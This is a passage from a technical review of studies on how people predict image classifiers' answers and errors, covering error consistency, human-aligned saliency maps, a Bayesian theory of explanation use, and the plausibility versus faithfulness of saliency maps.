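Researchers can test whether people project their own answers onto a model by asking them both for their answer and for their prediction of the model's. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) did this in *Won't you see my neighbor?* with 149 people and a classifier that sorted photographs by whether they were related to baseball. For each of 60 photographs, participants gave their own label and predicted the classifier's, then learned its actual label. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block of 20.

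People who saw only the photographs labeled about 98% of them correctly. If they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them, they would have scored just under 14 in each block. Their average scores were lower, at 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8, so they must sometimes have predicted that it would disagree, and those predictions were wrong more often than right.

This is evidence against a strict version of belief projection, in which people always expect the classifier to share their answer. But unlike Yang and colleagues' participants, these people received feedback after every photograph and could see that the classifier was wrong quite often. They also had a reason to look for its mistakes, because those who predicted best in the final block earned a bonus.

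From the second block onward, a separate group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors, the photographs most similar to it based on the classifier's features. Glasgow and colleagues reduced the 4,096 features that the classifier extracts from each photograph to a position on a two-dimensional map, then took the four closest photographs. If most of a soccer photograph's neighbors showed baseball, a participant might suspect that the classifier would label it "baseball".

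Seeing the neighbors improved people's predictions. The group that saw them averaged 13.9 points in the second block and 14.3 in the third, compared with 13.4 and 12.8 for the group that did not. The improvement is less impressive given that always expecting the classifier to be right would score 14. People tended to benefit when most of the neighbors belonged to the category the classifier chose, and to do worse when few did.

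The neighbors also affected what people thought the photographs showed. In the first block, before seeing any neighbors, the group that would see them labeled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. The figure fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of those who saw neighbors gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, meaning that they start to see the photograph as the classifier does, the reverse of assuming that the classifier sees it as they do.

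This could be a serious side effect for someone who supervises a classifier. An explanation that helps the supervisor predict a wrong answer is of little use if it also persuades them that the answer is right. Most prediction experiments cannot detect this because they do not ask participants what they themselves think the photograph shows.

### Whether the findings conflict

Yang and colleagues found that people missed most of a classifier's errors, while Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess its wrong answers. Much of the difference comes from the options that participants had. Yang and colleagues offered the true label on every error trial, so participants who projected their own answer onto the classifier could choose that label and be wrong. In Zhou and Firestone's study, participants who saw a daisy that a classifier called "jaguar" could choose "jaguar" or a random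 label, but not "daisy", so projection could not lead them to the same mistake.

The instructions differed too. Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine sometimes "gives surprising answers" and that these were the images that had caused them, so participants only had to judge how the machine would go wrong, not whether it would. A blog critique, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), argues that such results show that people can work out why a machine misclassified an image, not that they process images in the same way. People who know an answer is wrong can look for what might have caused it, but a supervisor usually isn't told when an answer is wrong.

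Even the results of Experiment 3b are consistent with belief projection. People who gave their own labels for fooling images matched the classifier on 10.0% of them, and people who tried to think like a machine matched it on 10.1%. Both groups may have picked the label that seemed to fit best, which was sometimes the classifier's label.

This explanation fits the results of Nartker and colleagues less well, because their participants could tell which photographs would cause errors. The choice of images alone does not explain that result, because Folke and colleagues also used natural adversarial images, and their participants predicted only about a quarter of the errors without seeing explanations.

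What people had to decide may explain more. In the task of Folke and colleagues, they had to be confident enough in an error to reject the true label. To say which of two photographs is more likely to be misclassified, they need only find one of them harder, even if they expect the classifier to get both right. Suppose a person sees one photograph that the classifier gets wrong and one that it gets right, and has to pick out the error. The person picks the photograph on which they would have predicted an error, and guesses if that applies to both or neither. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of success is:

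$$P(\text{picks the error}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

For people without explanations, this calculation gives about 59% with the figures from Yang and colleagues and about 61% with those from Folke and colleagues. So people who miss most errors in one task could beat chance in the other without knowing anything more about the classifier. They would do better still if they could compare how difficult the photographs look, even when they would not have predicted an error on either. The calculation counts every correctly predicted error as foresight, although some may have been the participants' own mistakes.

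People may therefore project onto the classifier both their answer and their sense of difficulty, expecting it to struggle where they do, or where they imagine another viewer would. A person may be certain that a photograph shows a beach umbrella and still find it an awkward view of one. To predict which wrong label the classifier will give, they must also notice what else the object resembles. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't look to be one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express this distinction.

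None of these experiments measured both how difficult people found each photograph and what label they would give it themselves, so they cannot show how much each contributes to people's predictions. The familiarity effect does not separate the two either, because an unfamiliar terrier makes people less certain of their own answer and also gives them a reason to think the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

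If people expect a model to give the same answers they would, a human-aligned model has to share their wrong answers to be predictable. Error consistency doesn't test this, because it only measures whether the model and people are right and wrong on the same images. If people instead expect the model to struggle where they do, it only has to fail more often on photographs they find hard, and its wrong answers can be quite different from theirs. Ordinary classifiers already meet this second condition to some extent. Yang and colleagues found that on photographs ResNet-50 labeled correctly, people without explanations made better predictions in the categories where the network was more accurate, which suggests that people and the network find some of the same categories hard. To make its errors easier to predict, an aligned model would have to match people's sense of difficulty more closely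 than ordinary classifiers do.

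## Whether models with human-like saliency maps make human-like errors

The neural harmonizer trains a model to match people's importance maps but not their mistakes. If harmonized models make more human-like mistakes, it must be because of the image regions they rely on.

Researchers can look for human-like mistakes by showing the same photographs to a model and people, then comparing which ones they get wrong. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two accurate observers agree on most photographs even if their mistakes are unrelated.

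### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure that allows for this. Error consistency is the agreement between two observers on which items they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $c_{exp}$ is what this share would be if their errors were independent. For a person with accuracy $p_h$ and a model with accuracy $p_m$, it is:

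$$c_{exp} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts. A negative value means they tend to fail on different items. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain the values between 0 and 1 in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. For two equally accurate observers, we would expect a kappa of 0.3 if one copied the other's successes and failures on 30% of the items and answered the rest independently.

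### How many errors projection can foresee

In a task with two labels, each photograph has only one wrong label, so a person and a model that are both wrong give the same answer. If the person always predicts that the model will give the same answer they do, the prediction is correct whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the person's fidelity equals the observed agreement.

The person's specificity, the share of the model's errors they foresee, also follows from kappa:

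$$\text{specificity} = \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{1-p_m} = (1-p_h) + \kappa\,\frac{1-c_{exp}}{2(1-p_m)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the person is right on 95% of photographs and the model on 80%. Expected agreement is then 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%. The table shows how well projection works at three values of kappa.

| Kappa | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement (fidelity) | Model errors foreseen (specificity) |
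|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 1% | 77% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 79.45% | 4.45% | 83.9% | about 22% |
| About 0.35 (the maximum) | 80% | 5% | 85% | 25% |

Specificity cannot exceed 25% if both accuracies stay the same, however human-like the model's errors are, because the person rarely errs. In 100 photographs, the model makes 20 errors and the person makes 5. Even if the model shares all 5 of the person's errors, the person expects the correct answer on the other 15 photographs that the model gets wrong.

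Higher accuracy can raise the share of a model's errors that a person can foresee. Suppose kappa between the model's errors and the person's is 0.3, and further training removes half of the model's errors, none of which the person shared. The person would then foresee roughly 45% of the remaining errors instead of 22%, although the model makes as many human-like mistakes as before.

The ceiling disappears if the person is less accurate than the model. With the two accuracies reversed, the person would match 89% of the model's errors at a kappa of 0.3. This would not help them catch those errors, because someone who predicts the model's answer by assuming it matches their own has no reason to think that answer is wrong.

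A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. In the example, a model could copy the person on 84% of the photographs, get all the others wrong, and still have a kappa of only about 0.35. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people necessarily approaches zero. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low values in earlier comparisons of people and networks at least partly to differences in accuracy. Harmonization also changes accuracy, so a change in kappa after harmonization would not by itself show that a model's errors had become more or less human-like.

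The 25% ceiling applies only to people who project their answers. Someone who projects their sense of difficulty can label a photograph correctly but still expect the model to fail on it because they found it hard. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains that when researchers compare a model with a panel of people, kappa reflects how closely the model's correct answers track the share of people who get each item right. Kappa therefore measures whether the model tends to fail on items that people find hard.

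People also differ from one another. Kappa averaged 0.489 across pairs of that paper's ten observers but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model whose errors resemble the group's may still make quite different errors from a particular supervisor.

### The harmonizer's animal-detection test

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two observers use a similar strategy. So if harmonization made a model recognize objects the way people do, its errors should become more consistent with theirs. Fel and colleagues tested something close to this by studying how people and networks use important regions to reach a decision.

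The experiment tested 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk on 200 ImageNet photographs, half of which contained an animal. Human importance maps for the photographs came from Clicktionary, a game similar to ClickMe in which one person reveals parts of a photograph and another tries to recognize it. The researchers used these maps to reveal between 1% and 100% of the important pixels against scrambled noise, and each participant saw only one version of any given photograph. Each photograph appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had 550 milliseconds in total to decide whether it contained an animal. The time limit was meant to restrict them to the fast first stage of visual processing, which today's networks probably model best.

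The networks classified the same partly revealed photographs. A network's answer counted as "animal" if its most probable category, out of the 1,000 in ImageNet, was an animal. Fel and colleagues plotted how accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. They normalized the curves because people working at this speed did not reach perfect accuracy.

Among ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less human-like curves. BagNet33, which labels only 63.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, was the closest match. Harmonized models, especially the vision transformer, did not follow this pattern. The ordinary version of that transformer used the visible features less efficiently than people or the harmonized version did.

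The training did not use people's decisions, so this is evidence that training on importance maps can change a model's behavior as well as its maps. But the test may have favored harmonized models, because it revealed the pixels that people consider important, and these models had learned to rely on such regions. They could do well with those pixels without failing on the same photographs as people.

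Average accuracy curves cannot show whether a person and a model fail on the same photographs. Suppose both are right on 80% of the photographs at some level of masking. Their curves meet at that point whether they share all their errors or none. Observed agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and kappa from −0.25 to 1. Comparing their answers photograph by photograph would be especially useful here because the task has only two possible answers, so observed agreement would equal how often the person could correctly predict the model's answer by assuming it matched their own.

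### Similar maps and similar behavior

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, examined the relationship between maps and behavior more directly. Their main aim was to find out which saliency methods best capture the strategies of networks and people. They used 11 networks and 12 saliency methods in a task with ten kinds of object, where each trial offered a choice between two objects. They paired each network with the one whose pattern of accuracy across photographs was most similar. ResNet-50, for example, was paired with VGG19, an older convolutional network. For each pair and each saliency method, they did the following:

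1. They computed saliency maps for both networks and measured how similar the maps were.
2. They used one network's maps to mask the photographs, keeping only the pixels with the highest scores.
3. They gave the masked photographs to both networks and correlated the networks' accuracies across photographs.

If similar maps go with similar behavior, the methods that produce the most similar maps in the first step should produce the highest correlations in the third. This was true for most networks. For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.70. The reported figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the highest correlation across several levels of masking for each network.

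The experiment compares saliency methods applied to the same pair of networks. Testing the claim about harmonized models requires comparing different networks, to see whether those with more human-like maps make more human-like errors. One comparison across the two studies counts against the claim. In MAPS, ConvNext best matched people's accuracy pattern on unmasked photographs, but in the harmonizer paper its gradient maps were much less human-like than those of the best ordinary network.

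The two studies used different photographs, and Muzellec and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for the task. Instead of kappa, they used a measure that correlates accuracy across photographs. More accurate networks scored higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 11 networks. Even so, the comparison suggests that a network can behave relatively like people without having human-like gradient maps.

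The same team's tests with people suggest one reason why a model with human-like saliency maps might not make human-like errors. When people saw only the object, without the background, they still chose correctly 93% of the time, but their accuracy on each of 40 photographs correlated only 0.38 with accuracy on the full versions. When masks showed the spots that had helped people most in earlier trials, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.56.

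Seeing the object therefore let people recognize it but did not reproduce their usual pattern of difficulty. Part of the reason may be statistical, since there is little variation to correlate when people are nearly always right. Backgrounds may also cause some of people's errors. People mark the regions that help them recognize an object, so an importance map may leave out whatever misleads them. A model trained to match the map could then avoid mistakes that people make.

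The choice of saliency method complicates any such comparison because it heavily affects whether a model's maps count as human-like, as it did for the harmonized transformer's gradient and rollout maps. Muzellec and colleagues also found that maps differed far more between methods than between separately trained copies of the same network.

### How closely models' errors match people's

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, average error consistency (kappa) was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system and was a leading model on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its errors were still much more consistent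 with ResNet-50's (0.711) than with people's (0.066).

More recent models have reached higher values. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. These figures and those from 2020 do not show a trend, because the images and accuracies differ.

Small differences between models are hard to establish. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed an influential comparison of 52 models with people and found that the gap between people and models was probably real, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. In simulations with 400 trials, the 95% interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracies of around 75%. An experiment on whether harmonization makes errors more human-like would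 need at least that many trials, unless the effect was very large.

When a task has more than two labels, kappa also overstates how many wrong answers projection can predict, because it does not consider which wrong label each observer chose. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, illustrate the problem with two equally accurate systems, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which considers only the items that both observers get wrong:

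$$\text{MA} = \frac{m_{obs} - m_{exp}}{1 - m_{exp}}$$

The observed share, $m_{obs}$, is the proportion of these joint errors on which both observers chose the same wrong label. The expected share, $m_{exp}$, is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each observer uses each label. A projecting person foresees the model's wrong label only when both mislabel the same photograph and choose the same label. If the labels matched on half of the joint errors in the earlier example with a kappa of 0.3, the person would foresee about 11% of the model's errors instead of 22%.

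The paper also proposes class-level error similarity, which compares how often two systems confuse each category with each of the others. It needs only these totals, so researchers can use it even when two systems have not classified the same images. It is less informative about individual predictions, because two systems could mistake bears for cats equally often but on different photographs. Across the three measures (error consistency and the two new ones), pairs of models tended to make the most similar errors and human-model pairs the least similar. Mostly on heavily distorted images, some pairs of observers had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, meaning that they failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers.

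Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied error consistency and misclassification agreement to 31 models, using 14 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. Because blur settings are not comparable with noise settings, the researchers graded distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They divided the conditions into four groups and left the hardest group out of the model comparisons because people were only guessing there.

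The models belonged to three families, and their ranking depended on how hard the images were for people:

| Model family | Moderately difficult images | Very difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, trained on images with text | Among the most human-like | Among the most human-like |
| Convolutional networks | Similar to vision-language models | Least human-like |
| Vision transformers | Least human-like | Similar to vision-language models |

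No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The transformers ranked low on moderately difficult images even though they were often at least as accurate as the other models. The family rankings are based on responses from only four people per condition, and the tests comparing families treat models as the sample, so they do not account for uncertainty in the human data.

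Moderate distortions often led different people to the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues describe these as false leads and found that some also misled models. People who recognize the object could still predict such errors if they also notice what else it resembles. On very difficult images, people's wrong answers varied more, so there were fewer common human errors for a model to share.

Xu and colleagues write that a model with human-like errors is more predictable and interpretable, but they did not ask anyone to predict a model's behavior. None of the 31 models was trained on human importance maps. The differences between model families show that other factors, possibly including training on text or the network's architecture, can make errors more or less human-like.

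### Models that are uncertain where people are

Training models on similarity judgments has brought them closer to people's sense of difficulty. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; also published in *Nature* in 2025) presents AligNet, a method based on a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. The researchers first adjusted a large vision model to reproduce people's choices and their uncertainty. They then used this teacher model to judge many new sets of three ImageNet photographs and trained other models to match its judgments.

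To test the results, the researchers collected new human choices and response times, and treated the response times as a sign of uncertainty. They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of the three pairwise similarities in each set of three images. Entropy is highest when all three pairs are equally similar and no image stands out.

When the three images came from broadly different categories, the correlation between ordinary models' uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.014 and 0.184. After AligNet training, it was between 0.479 and 0.506. The correlation also rose for sets that required finer distinctions and for sets that tested the boundary between categories. Ordinary models had already reached 0.208 to 0.432 on the boundary sets, which are probably the closest of the three kinds of set to ordinary classification.

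This kind of alignment could help people who expect a model to struggle where they do, but only if the model's classification errors follow the same pattern. The uncertainty results don't show this because they concern similarity judgments. A model can be uncertain about which of three animals is the odd one out and still label all three correctly.

AligNet training also improved accuracy on natural adversarial images by up to 9.5 percentage points. People get most of these photographs right, so they would rarely foresee a model's errors on them by assuming it would answer as they do. If training removes such errors and leaves the ones that people share, people who make this assumption will foresee a larger share of the remaining errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues report overall accuracy on these images, which does not show whether people would make the remaining errors too.

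## How people infer a model's answer from a saliency map, and when the map misleads

A saliency map may help people predict a model even if the model's errors do not resemble their own, but how much it helps depends on what they conclude from it. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people first assume the model will give the same answer they would. People then compare the model's map with the one they would draw to justify each possible answer, and shift toward the answer whose imagined map matches best.

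Suppose a classifier has to label a photograph of a barn as "barn" or "flagpole". Most people would mark the building to justify "barn", but they might mark the weathervane to justify "flagpole" because it is tall and thin. A saliency map centered on the weathervane therefore makes it seem more likely that the classifier answered "flagpole", even to someone certain that the photograph shows a barn.

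### From similarity to belief

The theory expresses this comparison with Bayes' rule, which combines an initial belief with new evidence. For a photograph $x$, a saliency map $e$ and a candidate label $c$, the person's belief that the model answered $c$ is:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the person's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how readily the person would give the map $e$ as an explanation for the label $c$. The denominator adds up the prior times the likelihood for every candidate label, so that the updated beliefs sum to 1.

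The likelihood depends on how similar the model's map is to $e^P_c$, the map that people would draw for the label $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c))\big]$$

The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. The constant $\lambda$ is the theory's only free parameter, and a larger value makes people more sensitive to differences between maps. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the two maps, calculated over all pixels $i$:

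$$\text{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

The similarity between two maps is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have no highlighted pixels in common. If a model's map evenly highlights a quarter of the area that people would mark, and nothing else, the similarity is 0.5. A map confined to a dog's face is therefore only a moderate match for a drawing of the whole dog.

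According to the paper's appendix, the researchers took the single model map that participants saw and compared it with people's drawings for the true label, then with their drawings for the rival label. The main equations instead write the map as a function of the label, as though participants saw a separate map for each one.

With only two labels, the theory reduces to a simple rule. If $s_t$ is the map's similarity to the drawing for the true label $t$, and $s_r$ its similarity to the drawing for the rival label $r$, then:

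$$\frac{P(t \mid e, x)}{P(r \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(t \mid x)}{P(r \mid x)}\; e^{\lambda (s_t - s_r)}$$

The map affects the person's belief only through the difference between the two similarities. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the model will give the true label, so the odds are 4 to 1. Let $\lambda$ be 5, a value chosen for illustration and not estimated from the study. If the map's similarity is 0.4 for the true label and 0.7 for the rival, the odds are multiplied by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. They fall to about 0.89 to 1, so the person is now about 47% sure. The table compares this case with two others.

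| Similarity to the true label's drawing | Similarity to the rival's drawing | Belief that the model gave the true label | Belief that it gave the rival label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

More confident people need stronger evidence to change their minds. To lower their belief to 0.5, the map has to fit the rival label better by about 0.28 if their prior is 0.8, and by about 0.59 if it is 0.95.

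### How well the theory predicts people's answers

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory in a preregistered study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs, 30 that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels ResNet-50 had given. One was the true label, and the other was ResNet-50's wrong answer or, if it had been right, a category it tended to confuse with the true one.

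Without seeing maps, 41 participants predicted the classifier's answers, and their average responses served as the prior in the calculation. Another 46 did the same task with maps. Two other groups drew their own maps, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the rival labels. The researchers averaged these drawings for each photograph and label.

People without maps expected the classifier to give the true label on 73% of trials. This is consistent with belief projection, but also with people assuming that the classifier is usually right. The table shows people's fidelity, as implied by the paper's regression results.

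| Classifier's answer | People without maps | People with maps | The theory's prediction for people with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

Maps helped people foresee the classifier's errors but had little effect on how well they predicted its correct answers. The theory reproduced this pattern without using the classifier's actual answer in its calculation. Maps raised fidelity by an average of 8 percentage points across the 89 photographs, but lowered it on 33 of them. Some of those decreases may be due to chance, because with groups of this size the difference between two rates on a single photograph has a standard error of up to about 11 points.

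Across photographs, the theory's predicted fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the fidelity of people who saw maps. This is a close match, but the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and the comparison of maps explains only part of the correlation. The theory starts from the answers of people who saw no maps, which already differ greatly between photographs. In both the data and the theory, fidelity was also much higher when the classifier was right than when it was wrong, and that alone would produce a substantial correlation.

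A better test is whether the theory predicts people's responses more accurately than the prior does. The researchers fitted $\lambda$ to 88 photographs, predicted responses to the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. Including the maps reduced the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). People's responses thus depended on the maps in roughly the way the theory describes.

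The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Cosine similarity reduced error slightly, by 0.005, compared with a measure that adds up the differences between pixels. The exponential likelihood also did better than one based on a symmetric beta distribution, but that alternative treats a similarity of 0.2 like a similarity of 0.8. Many other rules that make a label more likely when the match is better might have done as well.

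The drawings may not be quite what the theory requires either. For true labels, people were asked to enclose the named object. For rival labels, people were asked to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to" when it decided that the photograph contained the named object, so only this group was guessing about a machine. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels, because their drawings differed too much from the average. This was meant to remove inattentive participants, but it may also have removed people with unusual but sincere expectations. Applying the preregistered rule, which was even stricter, did not change the conclusions.

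### What the theory implies for human-aligned models

If the theory is right, training a model on human importance maps should make its correct answers easier to predict from its saliency maps. People sometimes doubt that a model answered correctly because it relied on a strange region. If the map shows that the model relied on the region they expected, they should be more confident that it gave the true label.

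Errors are harder, partly because two labels often call for the same map. Someone who had to justify "Yorkshire terrier" and "silky terrier" for the same photograph would probably mark the dog's head both times. The similarities $s_t$ and $s_r$ are then equal for any map the model could produce, and the person's belief stays where it was. Slight differences between the drawings leave little more room. If the drawings for the two labels have a cosine similarity of $q$, the largest possible difference is:

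$$|s_t - s_r| \le \sqrt{2 - 2q}$$

For $q = 0.98$, this limit is 0.2, so with $\lambda = 5$ no map could lower a belief of 0.8 below about 0.60. The limit depends on what people would draw, so making the model's maps more human-like does not remove it. This may be one reason why *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found no saliency method that helped people predict a model's answers for two similar kinds of fox.

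Even when the two labels call for different maps, people will misread the map if the model relies on the region they expect for the correct label and still gives the wrong answer. Suppose the classifier calls the barn a "flagpole" but its map highlights the building. In the illustration, the map might have a similarity of 0.7 to the drawing for "barn" and 0.4 to the drawing for "flagpole". The person's belief that the classifier answered "flagpole" would fall from 20% without the map to 5% with it, so the map would make the error harder to foresee.

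A saliency map can reveal an error if the model relies on an unexpected region when it is wrong. Human-aligned training could make such errors easier to notice. But if the trained model relies on the expected region whether it is right or wrong, people can no longer use the map to spot its errors.

### Whether people believe wrong predictions that come with a map

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how readily people accept a classifier's wrong predictions when they see an explanation. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the classifier's prediction and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the category names so that participants would have to judge by the explanation rather than their own knowledge. Each test of one explanation method on one task had 50 participants.

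With Grad-CAM maps, participants accepted 67.2% of wrong predictions about bird species and 72.4% of correct ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 55.2% of wrong predictions and 70.8% of correct ones. If half of the predictions were correct, participants would judge about 53% of the bird predictions and 58% of the ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. With the three other explanation methods tested on birds, participants accepted between 53.6% and 62.8% of wrong predictions.

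Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a model's prediction after seeing an explanation for it. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because the category names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The participants may instead have assumed that the classifier was usually right. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM maps did little to correct the belief that the classifier was right, but it does not show that the maps caused that belief.

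The study found almost no correlation between how well a map was centered on the object and how confident participants were. It therefore does not show that wrong predictions were convincing because the maps covered the expected region, and it counts against the idea that people trust any map that falls on the object. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto, in which people compare a map with what they would draw for particular labels, because participants who do not know the predicted label cannot make that comparison.

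In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible categories, and had to pick the map for the correct category. On birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When asked instead which category the classifier had chosen, they picked the map for that category on 53.6% of its errors, so the maps contained some information about the classifier's wrong answers. But these participants could compare maps for four categories, while people who supervise a classifier would usually see only the map for its chosen answer.

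*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's design, arguing that detailed ratings of vague concepts are unreliable because people use the ratings differently, and that HIVE changes how some models present their explanations. Most of the criticism concerns models that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, not Grad-CAM. The objection to ratings could also apply to the confidence ratings, but it does not apply to the task in which people chose among four maps.

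### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A saliency map can match people's expectations without showing what the model relies on. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility (how closely an explanation resembles the one a person would give) from faithfulness (how well it reflects what drives the model's output). In the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto, people judge a map by how plausible it is for each label and have no way to check its faithfulness.

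In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the plausibility and faithfulness of saliency maps. To measure plausibility, they compared the maps with eye-tracking records of where people looked while either naming the object in a photograph or explaining why a given label was right. To measure faithfulness, they gradually removed the regions that a map highlighted and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. They also added those regions to a black image and recorded how much the confidence rose.

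The human attention maps were less faithful to two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, than Grad-CAM maps were. People and the classifiers apparently relied on somewhat different regions, even though both classifiers labeled about 90% of the photographs correctly. Attention maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task. The researchers suggest that people look only at what they need when naming an object, but look for all the relevant evidence when explaining a label.

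Liu and colleagues then developed HAG-XAI, a method that learns to draw saliency maps resembling human attention. For an image classifier, the map is:

$$S = G_\gamma * \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_\alpha * \varphi_\alpha(\partial y / \partial A^k)\big) \odot \varphi_\beta(A^k)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's score for the label and $A^k$ is a feature channel in a late layer of the network. The functions $\varphi_\alpha$ and $\varphi_\beta$ rescale positive and negative values separately, and $G_\alpha$ and $G_\gamma$ blur the result. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method has only eight adjustable numbers, four for the rescaling and four for the blurring. Training adjusts them to make the maps as similar as possible to human attention maps and leaves the classifier unchanged.

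On image classification, HAG-XAI made the saliency maps more plausible but, in most comparisons, slightly less faithful. Their correlations with human attention in the explanation task were above 0.7. The classifier itself did not change, so people would see a more familiar picture of the same model.

The theory suggests this could make people worse at predicting the classifier's errors. In the earlier illustration, an unexpected map lowered the belief in the true label from 0.80 to 0.47. If the new method raises that map's similarity to the true label's drawing from 0.4 to 0.7, and its similarity to the rival's drawing stays at 0.7, the belief returns to 0.80. The classifier still makes the same error, but the map no longer gives people a reason to expect it. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the classifiers' answers, so no experiment has confirmed this effect for HAG-XAI.

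A saliency map can sometimes be made both more plausible and more faithful. Liu and colleagues also tested two models that locate vehicles and people in driving scenes. In most comparisons, human attention maps were a better guide to what these models relied on than existing saliency methods were. HAG-XAI generally improved both plausibility and faithfulness, and the improvement in faithfulness carried over to photographs of everyday objects. The researchers infer that people and these models use similar features to find vehicles, and that the existing saliency methods failed to capture this similarity.

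Some of the improvement may reflect noise in the original maps. For one of the two models, blurring alone raised the correlation with human attention from 0.36 to 0.67, and the complete method reached 0.69. Blurring also produced most of the gain in faithfulness on the test that adds regions to a black image. A map's plausibility was not a good guide to its faithfulness on an individual photograph. The correlation between the two was only 0.09 for one model and 0.18 for the other on the test that adds regions, and there was no reliable correlation on the test that removes them.

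Plausibility is therefore a risky measure of an explanation's quality. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) propose a benchmark that relies on it. They recorded the eye movements of 62 people explaining image labels, trained a model to imitate the resulting attention maps, and ranked three saliency methods by how closely their maps matched the imitations. They reason that a good method should identify important features much as people do. But if a classifier recognizes horses by the surrounding fence, a faithful map has to highlight the fence, and the benchmark would give it a low score. Developers who chose a method by this score could end up hiding the behavior that users most need to know about.

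### What people and a network recognize from the same regions

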